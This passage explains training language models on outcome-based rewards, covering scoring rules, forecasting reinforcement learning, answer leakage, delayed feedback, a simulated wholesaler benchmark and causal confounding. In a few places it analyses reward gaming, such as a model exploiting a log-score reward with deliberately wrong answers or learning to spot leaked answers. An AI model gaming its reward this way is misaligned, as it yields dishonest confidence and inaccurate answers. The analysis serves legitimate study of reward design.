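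A check on the final answer also ignores how the model reached it. Suppose the assistant tells the owner that each dollar off the price requires 250 more sales, so a $2 cut means she must sell 1,500 items. The answer is correct and receives the full reward, but the rule is wrong: at $17 it gives 1,750 items, when she would need to sell 2,000. Training would strengthen the rule along with the answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds a second reward for each sentence of the reasoning that the evidence supports. This would catch a false premise, but true sentences can still fail to establish a conclusion, and judging whether each step follows is a separate problem.

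Advice can be bad even when its statements are true, its sources are good and its reasoning is sound. Every claim in the reply to the shop owner passes a fact-check, but no source available when she asks can show how many people will buy at $18.

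## Training on events that later resolve

At the end of the month, the owner can count how many items she sold at $18. If the assistant had given a probability that she would sell at least 1,500, it could be scored against that count. Forecasting provides the cleanest outcome signal, because the event settles the question and a forecast of an election or a storm normally doesn't affect the outcome. The signal is less clean for the shop, because a forecast that leads the owner to cut her price also changes her sales.

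### The Brier score

One event can't show whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been as good as anyone could make. But a developer can choose a score on which an honest forecaster does best over many events. The usual choice is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

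If the true chance is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and the other term is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. For an event with a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 0.70 has an average penalty of 0.21. A forecast of 0.99 has an average penalty of about 0.29, which is worse than forecasting 0.50 every time.

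Some natural-looking scores are not proper. One is absolute error, the distance between p and y. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, an honest forecast of 0.70 has an average error of 0.42, while a false claim of certainty that it will happen averages only 0.30. Training on absolute error would therefore push a model towards 0 and 1. The logarithmic score, −ln of the probability given to what happened, is proper and works like the pretraining loss. It is harsher than the Brier score because its penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

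### Confidence in answers that are already known

The Brier score also works on questions with known answers, where the uncertain event is whether the model's own answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence p, with the reward

c − (p − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It might seem that a model could exploit this by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0, which earns a perfect Brier score. But an answer with a chance q of being right, honestly reported, earns q² on average, so the likeliest answer still earns the most. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the trick would work. An honest 50 percent guess would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while the deliberately wrong answer would earn 0.

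Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Rewarding only correctness produced 63.0 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term to the reward produced 62.1 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03.

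### From several forecasts to one update

To train a model on future events, a developer needs a question with a deadline, a date for the forecast, and a way to hide everything published after that date. The model writes several forecasts, each with its own reasoning. Once the event resolves, a program or a second language model records the outcome, and each forecast receives a reward, usually the negative of its Brier score. The training algorithm then makes forecasts whose rewards were above the group's average more likely.

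Suppose the model gives four forecasts for an event whose true chance is 70 percent. The table shows how far each reward is above or below the group's average. The last column repeats the average after GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, divides these gaps by the group's standard deviation.

| Forecast | If it happens | If it doesn't | Average | Average after the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
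| 0.5 | −0.12 | +0.23 | −0.018 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.013 | −0.09 |
| 0.7 | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.023 | +0.28 |
| 0.9 | +0.12 | −0.33 | −0.018 | +0.46 |

When the event happens, training favors the forecast of 0.9. The honest forecast of 0.7 does better only across many such events, because the rarer failures count heavily against 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.09 when the event happens and 0.21 when it doesn't, undoes this by weakening the training signal from failures more than the signal from successes. The model then trains as if the event had an 85 percent chance.

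*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for events with any number of possible outcomes. For a large group of forecasts, the division changes the target for each outcome to its true probability divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, rescaled so that the targets sum to one. This can make forecasts more or less extreme, depending on the spreads. Ye and colleagues trained the same model with and without the division. With it, the model's forecasts were too extreme and scored worse, although the model picked the right outcome about as often.

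The same problem appeared in an earlier experiment. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. With standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share was 7.9 percent. Some extreme forecasts are justified, so these shares don't measure overconfidence directly. But the model trained with standard GRPO also gave a probability of exactly 0 to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with the French president, which was an error because the event was unlikely but possible.

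Removing the division caused some replies to switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence or break off into fragments, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish and for missing explanations. They also tried ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward and doesn't divide by the spread.

Questions without a fixed list of outcomes require the model to give an answer as well as a probability. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. When they used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time. By the arithmetic above, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the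 0 for "Unknown", so the reward does little to encourage attempts at hard questions.

Chandak and colleagues added an extra point for each right answer, which raises the average score for that guess to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still scores highest on average by stating its confidence honestly. "Unknown" fell to about 4 percent of answers, and accuracy rose without worsening the Brier score.

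### Replaying past events without the answer

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so most developers use events that have already resolved and show the model only what people could have known beforehand. They can then reward a six-month forecast within seconds, provided the answer hasn't leaked to the model.

Answers can leak through a model's pretraining text if it covered the event, so developers choose events from after the model's release or after the end of its training text. They can also leak through the questions. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles. Among the questions that passed the first checks, more than 40 percent contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Another model rewrote these questions, and a text search removed any that still gave the answer away. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions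 made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for giveaways. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which the team had removed only the leaks.

News articles also leak answers. Publishers update old pages, and today's search rankings reflect what later proved important. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly copies of news sites and excluded articles from the month before each question's resolution date. But some outlets report events late, so an article dated before the supposed resolution date may already contain the answer.

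The choice of questions can also give away the outcome. Suppose that in June a developer collects resolved questions of the form "Will this company be sold by December?" These questions resolve early only if the sale goes through, so the answer is almost always yes. Turtel and colleagues kept only questions whose original closing date had passed in their test set.

They also trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led it to memorise outcomes. Chandak and colleagues made five passes through their data and saw no notable difference between date order and random order, so the risk of memorisation may depend on the questions or the training settings.

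Strict filtering can also remove information a model needs. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web during training. They blocked prediction markets, removed pages and lines with dates after the forecast date, and had an AI judge reject anything that might reveal the outcome. In one published example, the trained model had to forecast whether Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026, as of June 11. The filter rejected two pages the model tried to open, including a Wikipedia article on the 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal. The model fell back on old material and wrote notes as if the 2024 election were still undecided. It gave a probability of 20 percent. No meeting took place, so the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04. This example comes from a test, but in training the same score would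 have reinforced the outdated reasoning.

### Waiting for live events

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the answers can't leak. At 20:00 each day, the system gives the model 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature. The model makes four attempts at each question and must search the web at least once before it answers. The system stores every search, result and probability. At 20:30 the next evening, it looks up the outcomes, adds the rewards to the stored attempts and updates the model.

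Han and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days for all three models. The final versions also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not trained on.

Some of that gain could reflect better use of other people's forecasts. The models could look up betting odds, and Han and colleagues did not measure how much this helped. Afifi and colleagues found that hiding the market price worsened Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075 for the large commercial models they tested and by about 0.04 for their own, several times the effect of any training they measured. With the price visible, every model's forecasts moved towards the market's, and none reliably beat the market.

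Live training is also slow. On an average day, 35.65 percent of the 500 questions had no retrievable answer by the next evening, which left about 320 with answers. At that rate, collecting 10,000 questions, as many as Turtel and colleagues used from Polymarket, would take a month, even though every question resolves within a day.

### What the training has achieved

Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 machine-written questions to their 10,000 from Polymarket and tested the resulting model on 1,265 later questions. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 past events, with the logarithmic score as the reward. Some of its test questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and the rest came from the same automatic process as its training questions. The table gives Brier scores and calibration errors before and after training. The test sets differ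 in difficulty, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| *Future-as-Label*, 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| *Future-as-Label*, 500 machine-written questions | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |

On Metaculus questions, training improved the model's Brier score by 27 percent and halved its calibration error. However, the untrained model had scored 0.247, barely better than answering 50 percent to every question, so it had plenty of room to improve. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model only improved the score to 0.239, so the gain from training didn't come from averaging out noise. The trained model also beat a related model with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.

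The table's result for Turtel and colleagues comes from combining seven forecasts after training with ReMax. It was significantly better than the 0.202 scored by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, but the market price at the time of each forecast was better than both, at 0.151. In a simulation of one-share bets, the trained model still made a profit of $52 after spending $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions with market prices between 40 and 60 percent. When the price indicated high confidence, the model's bets against the market did no better than chance.

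Claims that a trained model matches larger ones need a baseline. Afifi and colleagues report that their trained model, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, where lower is better. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 percent every time, and the betting crowd scored 0.189 on the same questions. The team had left out questions that the market considered nearly settled, which makes good scores harder to achieve. Training clearly improved calibration, with error falling from 0.185 to 0.128, and raised the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast from 79 percent to nearly all.

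Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search for news and forecast 1,028 events, most of them on several dates before they resolved. Because many questions had more than two options, they scored each forecast by adding up the squared errors over all the options, so lower is better. Equal probabilities for every option scored 0.771, the untrained model 0.731 and the trained model 0.626. Training on the same events with only one date each gave a score of 0.668, so a single outcome can usefully grade forecasts made at different times.

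They then gave both versions the articles that each had found, with no further searching. The trained model's articles improved scores by 0.014 to 0.016. When both versions had the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, and it scored 0.035 better without any articles. Most of the gain in this test came from turning evidence into probabilities better, and some of it didn't depend on evidence.

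### Whether forecasting practice improves factual answers

An early workshop abstract of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training on news forecasts "reduces hallucinations" on SimpleQA's short factual questions. If feedback from future events does make a model more truthful about the past, it would be useful far beyond forecasting.

In the full paper, Chandak and colleagues make a narrower claim, reporting that calibration improved on SimpleQA and on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. They suggest using this to reduce hallucination, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a confidence below 10 percent. The reduction depends on a rule that someone applies to the answers afterwards, and the model need not have learned any new facts.

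Better calibration may not help a user tell which answers to trust. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions right and gives 95 percent confidence each time. If training teaches it to give 10 percent each time, its calibration becomes perfect, but it still gets 90 questions wrong, and its right and wrong answers have the same confidence. A confidence threshold helps only if right answers tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones.

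Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA and tested it on six other sets of questions, including SimpleQA. Before training, a right answer had a 54 percent chance of receiving higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50 percent is chance. After training, the figure was 68 percent. Average calibration error fell from 0.40 to 0.21. Accuracy rose only from 53.3 to 56.2 percent, and Damani and colleagues conclude that the training did not improve accuracy on new subjects.

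Their model trained only on questions with known answers, so the improvement doesn't require future events. A similar reward may also explain the forecasting model's SimpleQA result. Separating the effect of the reward from the effect of forecasting would require training the same model with the same reward on past facts and on future events, then comparing the two versions. Chandak and colleagues did not report such a comparison. Their experiment is good evidence that practice at stating uncertainty carries over to other questions, but weak evidence that forecasting teaches facts.

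The benefits don't always carry over, even from one forecasting test to another. Ye and colleagues applied the method of Chandak and colleagues to GLM-4.5-Air. The model's Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark and worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another. The method trains on articles chosen in advance, but these tests required the model to search, and after training the model made about a third fewer searches and other tool calls. Ye and colleagues think this is why it gained less.

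### Comparison with human forecasters

The best AI forecasting systems now perform about as well as skilled people on ordinary forecasting questions. Metaculus has run a series of contests between a team of the ten best bots and a team of its professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, which is not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

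An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on its benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains that parity here means the results were statistically indistinguishable. He works with Preseen, which builds such systems, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

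These contests don't show how much outcome training contributed. Many of the leading systems combine language models from several companies, give them specialised data and have them debate the question. Developers also replay past events to improve a system's instructions and the information it receives, which uses outcomes without adjusting the model. Much of the progress also came because the underlying models improved in general.

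### Questions that never enter the training set

People and bots in these contests answer questions that somebody expected to resolve clearly within a few months. Training sets cover a narrower range of questions. Afifi and colleagues used forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead, on questions with at least $5,000 in bets. *Future-as-Label* discarded events whose outcome its AI checker couldn't establish with high confidence. Chandak and colleagues removed questions that the source article didn't clearly settle, questions with numbers as answers, and some other kinds, which left 7 percent of their candidates.

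Dropping unresolved questions can bias the training set as well as shrink it, because whether a question resolves on time often depends on the answer. Suppose 100 companies plan to launch a product tomorrow. Sixty go ahead, and news sites report all of these launches by the evening. Forty postpone, but the sites report only ten of the delays in time. If the developer drops the 30 unresolved questions, 60 of the remaining 70 companies launched. The forecast with the lowest Brier score on this training set is 86 percent, although the true rate is 60 percent. Honest forecasts still minimise the score, but the model learns the chance of an event among questions that resolve on time. Han and colleagues list postponed and canceled events among the reasons for missing answers in FutureWorld, though they did not test whether the missing answers biased the models.

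Questions about the consequences of a decision are even harder to include. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Newer systems may have improved, but nobody has shown that their success on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones. The shop owner's question adds another difficulty, because she wants to know whether she would earn more at $18 than at $20, and her accounts can show only what she earns at the price she chooses.

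## How delay and chance weaken feedback from results

Even if the shop owner's accounts could show whether the advice had worked, one shop's profits vary too much by chance to be much use for training a model, so a developer would need results from many shops. The number needed depends mainly on how much better one model's advice is than another's.

### How many results a comparison needs

Suppose a developer tries two versions of an assistant on similar shops and counts a success whenever a shop's profits are higher six months later. The usual formula for the number of shops needed per version is

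n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The constant 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80 percent chance of finding a real one.

If one version succeeds 80 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, the developer needs about 36 shops per version to tell them apart. If the rates are 52 and 50 percent, the developer needs about 9,800. Two versions of the same assistant will probably give similar advice, so the larger number is more realistic.

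Training can adjust the model a little after each batch of results, without waiting for a significant difference, and let the errors average out. But with 100 shops per version and success rates of 52 and 50 percent, the worse version would finish ahead in more than a third of batches, and each of those batches would push the model the wrong way.

### How much one result can teach

Information theory sets a ceiling on what a model can learn from one success or failure. If success has probability p, the result carries on average

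H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The maximum is one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. If success is only 2 percent likely, the average is 0.14 bits, because nearly every result is the failure that everyone expected.

The same limit applies to right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, which already provide less information per token than pretraining. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token provides about 3 bits late in pretraining, while a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens to receive a single bit. The essay also quotes Steve Newman's remark that a model managing month-long projects would get one bit of learning per month.

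An experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* supports this argument. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most about 320,000 bits of feedback, one per attempt. A small set of parameters should be able to hold that little information. Thinking Machines froze the model and trained an add-on with 3 million parameters, which did as well as training the whole model. To collect as many results on pricing advice, a developer would need 320,000 shops and a six-month wait.

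Small amounts of feedback can still be useful despite the one-bit ceiling. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, points out that reinforcement learning often produces large gains in as few as ten updates. Its explanation is that most of the information in pretraining concerns incidental wording, while every bit of reward concerns success at the task. These gains are possible only if the base model can already do the task some of the time. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) notes that training can still store answers the model produces often, although the ceiling limits what the model can learn about answers it doesn't produce.

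This defence suits mathematics better than shop advice, because the mark on a maths answer depends only on the answer, while a shop's result also depends on chance. If advice from two versions succeeds 52 and 50 percent of the time, each result carries almost one bit of information, but only about 0.0003 bits of that help identify which version gave the advice. With rates of 80 and 50 percent, the figure is 0.07 bits.

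### Which decision earned the result

When an assistant makes a single recommendation on prices, it is at least clear which decision the result relates to. If it manages the shop's buying for 90 days, the final profit reflects hundreds of choices, and working out which of them mattered is called the credit assignment problem. GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, avoids this problem by giving every token in an attempt the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, cites a software-engineering setup in which attempts averaged about 64 turns. If an attempt of that length failed, GRPO would penalize a wrong action at turn 3 and the dozens of correct actions after it equally.

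If an assistant makes one decision a day and each contributes equally and independently to the variation in a quarter's profit, the correlation between any one decision and that profit is 1/√90, or about 0.11. Detecting a correlation that small, with the same error rates as before, takes about 700 quarters.

Developers can instead compare individual steps across attempts, but those estimates are noisier. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two kinds of credit, weighting them at each step according to the probability the model assigned to its own response. Of the methods compared, this one had the highest average success rates on two simulated tasks, household chores and online shopping.

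A cleaner approach is to return to the moment before a decision and try a different one. Zhang shows that the average difference in results is an unbiased estimate of the decision's effect, provided both attempts start from exactly the same state and continue under the same rules. The estimated effect still depends on what the model does afterwards. For example, extra stock is worth more to a buyer who later prices it well.

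Without such a replay, it may be impossible to tell from the records even whether a decision helped or hurt. Suppose a street market brings a crowd on half of all days, the assistant orders extra stock on exactly those days, and the shop meets its profit target every day. The records don't mention the market. If the shop needed the extra stock on market days and extra stock would have done no harm on quiet days, always ordering extra would succeed 50 percentage points more often than never ordering extra. But if the shop would have met its target on market days anyway and extra stock would have caused a loss on quiet days, always ordering extra would succeed 50 points less often. The records would be identical in both cases. Zhang proves the general point with an abstract version of this example.

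### When the model has changed in the meantime

The basic reinforcement learning update assumes that the current model wrote the replies it is learning from. After a six-month wait, the developer has probably updated that model many times or replaced it. The standard correction, importance sampling, gives each old result the weight

w = π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x),

the probability of the reply under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. If the new model is twice as likely to write a reply, the result counts double. On average over many replies, this exactly corrects for the change in the model.

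The trouble is that a reply's probability is a product over its tokens, so small differences multiply. If each token in a 200-token reply is 2 percent more likely under the new model, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If each is 2 percent less likely, the weight is about 0.02. A few replies can therefore dominate the rest. Researchers measure this with the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

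With 100 results, one weighted 52 and the others 0.5, the effective sample size is less than 4.

Collecting more results helps only while the models remain close. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of ln w over replies the new model would write. For a 200-token reply, a divergence of 0.01 nats per token gives a D of 2 nats and requires about 7 samples, while 0.05 nats per token gives a D of 10 nats and requires about 22,000.

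Training can break down after a much shorter delay than six months. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition maths using answers that were ten updates old. They corrected for the delay by weighting each result, with weights capped at 8. The effective sample size still collapsed, and accuracy then dropped sharply, although this cap delayed the collapse longer than the other caps and filters they tried. Capping limits the influence of any one result but makes the correction inexact.

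Newer methods tolerate longer lags. Huang and colleagues kept training stable with data 128 updates old by taking smaller training steps when the effective sample size is low and adjusting the baseline subtracted from each reward. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports strong performance at lags of up to 271 updates. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that old answers still contain a useful signal, and traced the breakdown to updates that lower the probability of tokens the current model has already become less likely to write. Older data still hurts accuracy, though, which fell for every algorithm tested in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) as the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16.

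These lags all occur within a single training run, where old and new versions share the same base model. After six months, the versions could differ much more. The old model's probabilities may also be missing, and *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) describes this problem even within ordinary training systems. A developer who expects a late result would have to record the probabilities when the model writes the reply, or keep the old model.

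The weights also don't correct for changes in the world. A price cut that worked in December may fail in June, and reweighting the December result won't show whether it will. The live forecasting system described earlier largely avoids both problems because the correct answers arrive within a day.

### SMB Bench: a business with delayed consequences

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies these difficulties in SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler. A language model does the buying for a 90-day quarter. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with accounts. Each morning the model starts a new conversation, reads its own notes and the business's records, and orders stock. It can also protect an account against short deliveries, so that the simulator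 buys any missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

Many mistakes show up late or not at all. An empty shelf leaves no record of the shoppers who would have bought something, so low sales can look like low demand. A restaurant that receives less than it ordered cuts its later orders. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10 percent short, it orders two-thirds less. Emergency purchases keep customers but use up cash that the model needs for stock.

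Bansal and colleagues created six businesses, each with three versions of the quarter. In the normal version, short deliveries don't affect later orders. In the customer-loss version they do, and in the supplier-shock version the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from Day 21. The three versions are indistinguishable to the model on the first morning.

Sixteen models completed 859 quarters. Only three earned more on average than a rule that never adapts. The rule estimates demand from the past two weeks and orders that amount plus a small buffer from the cheapest supplier. It made $6,412 a quarter. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made $7,749, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon $7,703 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 $7,275, while the weakest model lost $8,667. In the quarters with delayed effects, Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the rule was small enough to be due to chance. A scripted buyer that follows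 wholesalers' usual practices made $10,795, so better results were possible.

The models often identified a problem without acting on it. Bansal and colleagues examined nine of them closely and found 136 cases in which a model wrote down a forecast of demand. In 107 of these, the model stocked less than 60 percent of its forecast. After seven days without broccoli, GPT-6 Astra recorded the shortage but kept ordering too little, and it ran out on nine of the next ten days.

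The nine models played 323 quarters in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 of these (21.4 percent), a model wrote that orders were falling because of its own shortfalls. In only 12 (3.7 percent), the model also protected all six accounts within three mornings of writing that note. Grok 4.7 wrote such a note in 26 quarters but never protected all six accounts in time.

These percentages understate how well some models coped, because a model that protects its customers from the start has few losses to explain and no late change to make. Gemini 4 Argon had protected every account by Day 14 in its customer-loss quarters, and GPT-6 Astra had protected nearly all of its accounts. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon learned from something close to an experiment. It protected two accounts on Day 2, saw on Day 10 that the other four had roughly halved their orders, and protected those four the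 same morning.

### Training on delayed consequences

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train open models to do better, first by grading each morning's onion order separately against the fixed rule. The daily scores rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the gains didn't carry over to other businesses. Onions share a truck, a minimum-order fee and a pool of cash with everything else the business buys. The daily score favored large orders, and some early versions ordered so much that the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter.

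Training a model to copy good buyers also failed. The team fine-tuned it on 65,235 actions from 44 of the most profitable runs, then had it take over from 24 saved mornings. The model stopped with an error 17 times and never beat the original run. This may be because the public records omit the reasoning behind each action.

In the method that showed more promise, the simulator replays an archived quarter up to a morning between Day 60 and Day 85, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, then plays the rest of the quarter four times. All four attempts have the same past as the archived run and face the same chance events, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. An attempt scores 1 if it finishes with more profit than the archived run and 0 if it doesn't. Every token in an attempt still gets the same credit, but the attempt covers 5 to 30 mornings instead of 90.

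Training weights each attempt by

(reward − group average) / group average.

The run used four updates and 64 attempts, in 16 groups of four. Each attempt either won or lost, so the rewards supplied at most 64 bits. If one attempt in a group won, it got a weight of +3 and the other three got −1. In 8 of the groups, all four attempts won or all four lost, so every weight in those groups was zero.

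Rewarding profit in dollars would supply more information per attempt than a win-or-lose reward, but it worked worse. An attempt that crashed scored about −$65,000. When one of four attempts crashed, the other three got a large positive weight even if they had done badly, so training reinforced mediocre play. Over the first four updates, the share of attempts that reached the end of the quarter fell from 100 to 69 percent, compared with 94 percent under the win-or-lose reward. The two methods also scaled their rewards differently, so the use of dollar profit may not be the only cause of the gap.

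Bansal and colleagues tested the model before and after training on a business that it had never seen, with 12 quarters for each version:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Withdrawals of customer protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

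Both versions had the same written instructions, which included a rule to protect every account from the first day, but the trained model followed it more consistently. In its worst quarter, the untrained model misread a single normal onion order and switched protection off 31 times in two days.

The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the 95 percent range runs from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. The share of heavy-loss quarters fell from 25 to 8 percent, a difference of only two quarters. All four heavy losses came from the eight supplier-shock quarters, and chance alone would split them three to one or more unevenly between the two models about half the time. On the business used for validation, the trained model scored higher only because the untrained one failed to finish a quarter and received a fixed penalty.

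A study would need about 55 quarters per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of $1,489, based on the arithmetic at the start of this section. A single real business would take almost 14 years to complete that many quarters.

The trained model also kept losing money. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and nearly 90 percent of that spending came when it could have bought the goods wholesale on credit. Bansal and colleagues suspect that one of their instructions, which capped inventory to avoid markdowns, left the model with too little stock.

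### Limits of a simulator

A model trained on SMB Bench can learn only about the consequences that the benchmark's designers programmed. They fitted shoppers' demand to public retail data and consulted wholesalers, but they chose the rule for how quickly a disappointed restaurant cuts its orders themselves. They also kept only the 18 of 42 candidate tasks that met their criteria. Tasks with delayed effects had to cause a measurable loss for a buyer who ignored the problem, so such effects may be more common in SMB Bench than in ordinary trade. All six businesses sell produce in the same way, and the final test used only one of them.

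A simulator also removes the obstacles that make real results hard to learn from. It can run a quarter without a three-month wait, return to the exact state of any morning, and repeat the same chance events for each attempt. A real wholesaler gets only one attempt at each morning, and the customers it loses may not come back.

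## Finding out whether the advice caused the result

If the shop owner follows the advice to cut prices and her shop closes, nobody can observe whether it would have survived at $20.

### Potential outcomes and confounding

Statisticians describe this problem by giving each shop two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result if the owner receives the advice, and Y(0) is the result if she doesn't. Here Y is 1 if the shop survives and 0 if it closes. The effect of the advice on one shop is

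Y(1) − Y(0),

but only one of the two numbers ever becomes known. A developer can still estimate the average effect by comparing shops that received the advice with shops that did not. That comparison is fair only if the two groups would have survived equally often without the advice.

Shops that received different advice usually would not have fared the same without it. An assistant is more likely to suggest a price cut to an owner who reports falling sales, and shops with falling sales are more likely to close whatever the owner does. The shop's condition is a confounder, a factor that affects both which advice the owner received and what happened to the shop. The table gives an invented example with 2,000 shops.

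| Condition | Advised to cut prices | Survived | Not advised | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Healthy | 200 | 180 (90%) | 800 | 640 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 1,000 | 680 (68%) |

The advice raises survival by 10 points among both struggling and healthy shops. Overall, though, the survival rate was 26 points lower for shops that received the advice than for those that didn't, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Most of the advised shops were struggling, so only 32 percent of them would have survived without the advice, while 68 percent of the other shops survived. The advice reduced that 36-point gap by 10 points, to 26.

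A reward based on the totals would discourage good advice. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the assistant on the conversations whose shops survived. Price cuts appear in half of all conversations but in only 420 of the 1,100 successful ones, or 38 percent, so the model learns to recommend them less often if its input doesn't include the shop's condition. If the input does include it, the model learns to recommend them more often, because within each group cuts are more common in the successful conversations than in all conversations. The share is 86 percent compared with 80 percent for struggling shops, and 22 percent compared with 20 percent for healthy ones.

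### Weighting by the chance of receiving the advice

With two kinds of shop, a developer can simply compare like with like. Real records may contain dozens of characteristics, and few shops will match on all of them. Inverse-probability weighting avoids the need for exact matches. It divides each result by the probability that a shop with those characteristics would receive the advice it got. Let p(x) be the chance that a shop with record x is told to cut prices, and let A be 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. For N shops, the estimated survival rates with and without the advice are

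(1/N) · Σ A · Y / p(x) and (1/N) · Σ (1 − A) · Y / (1 − p(x)).

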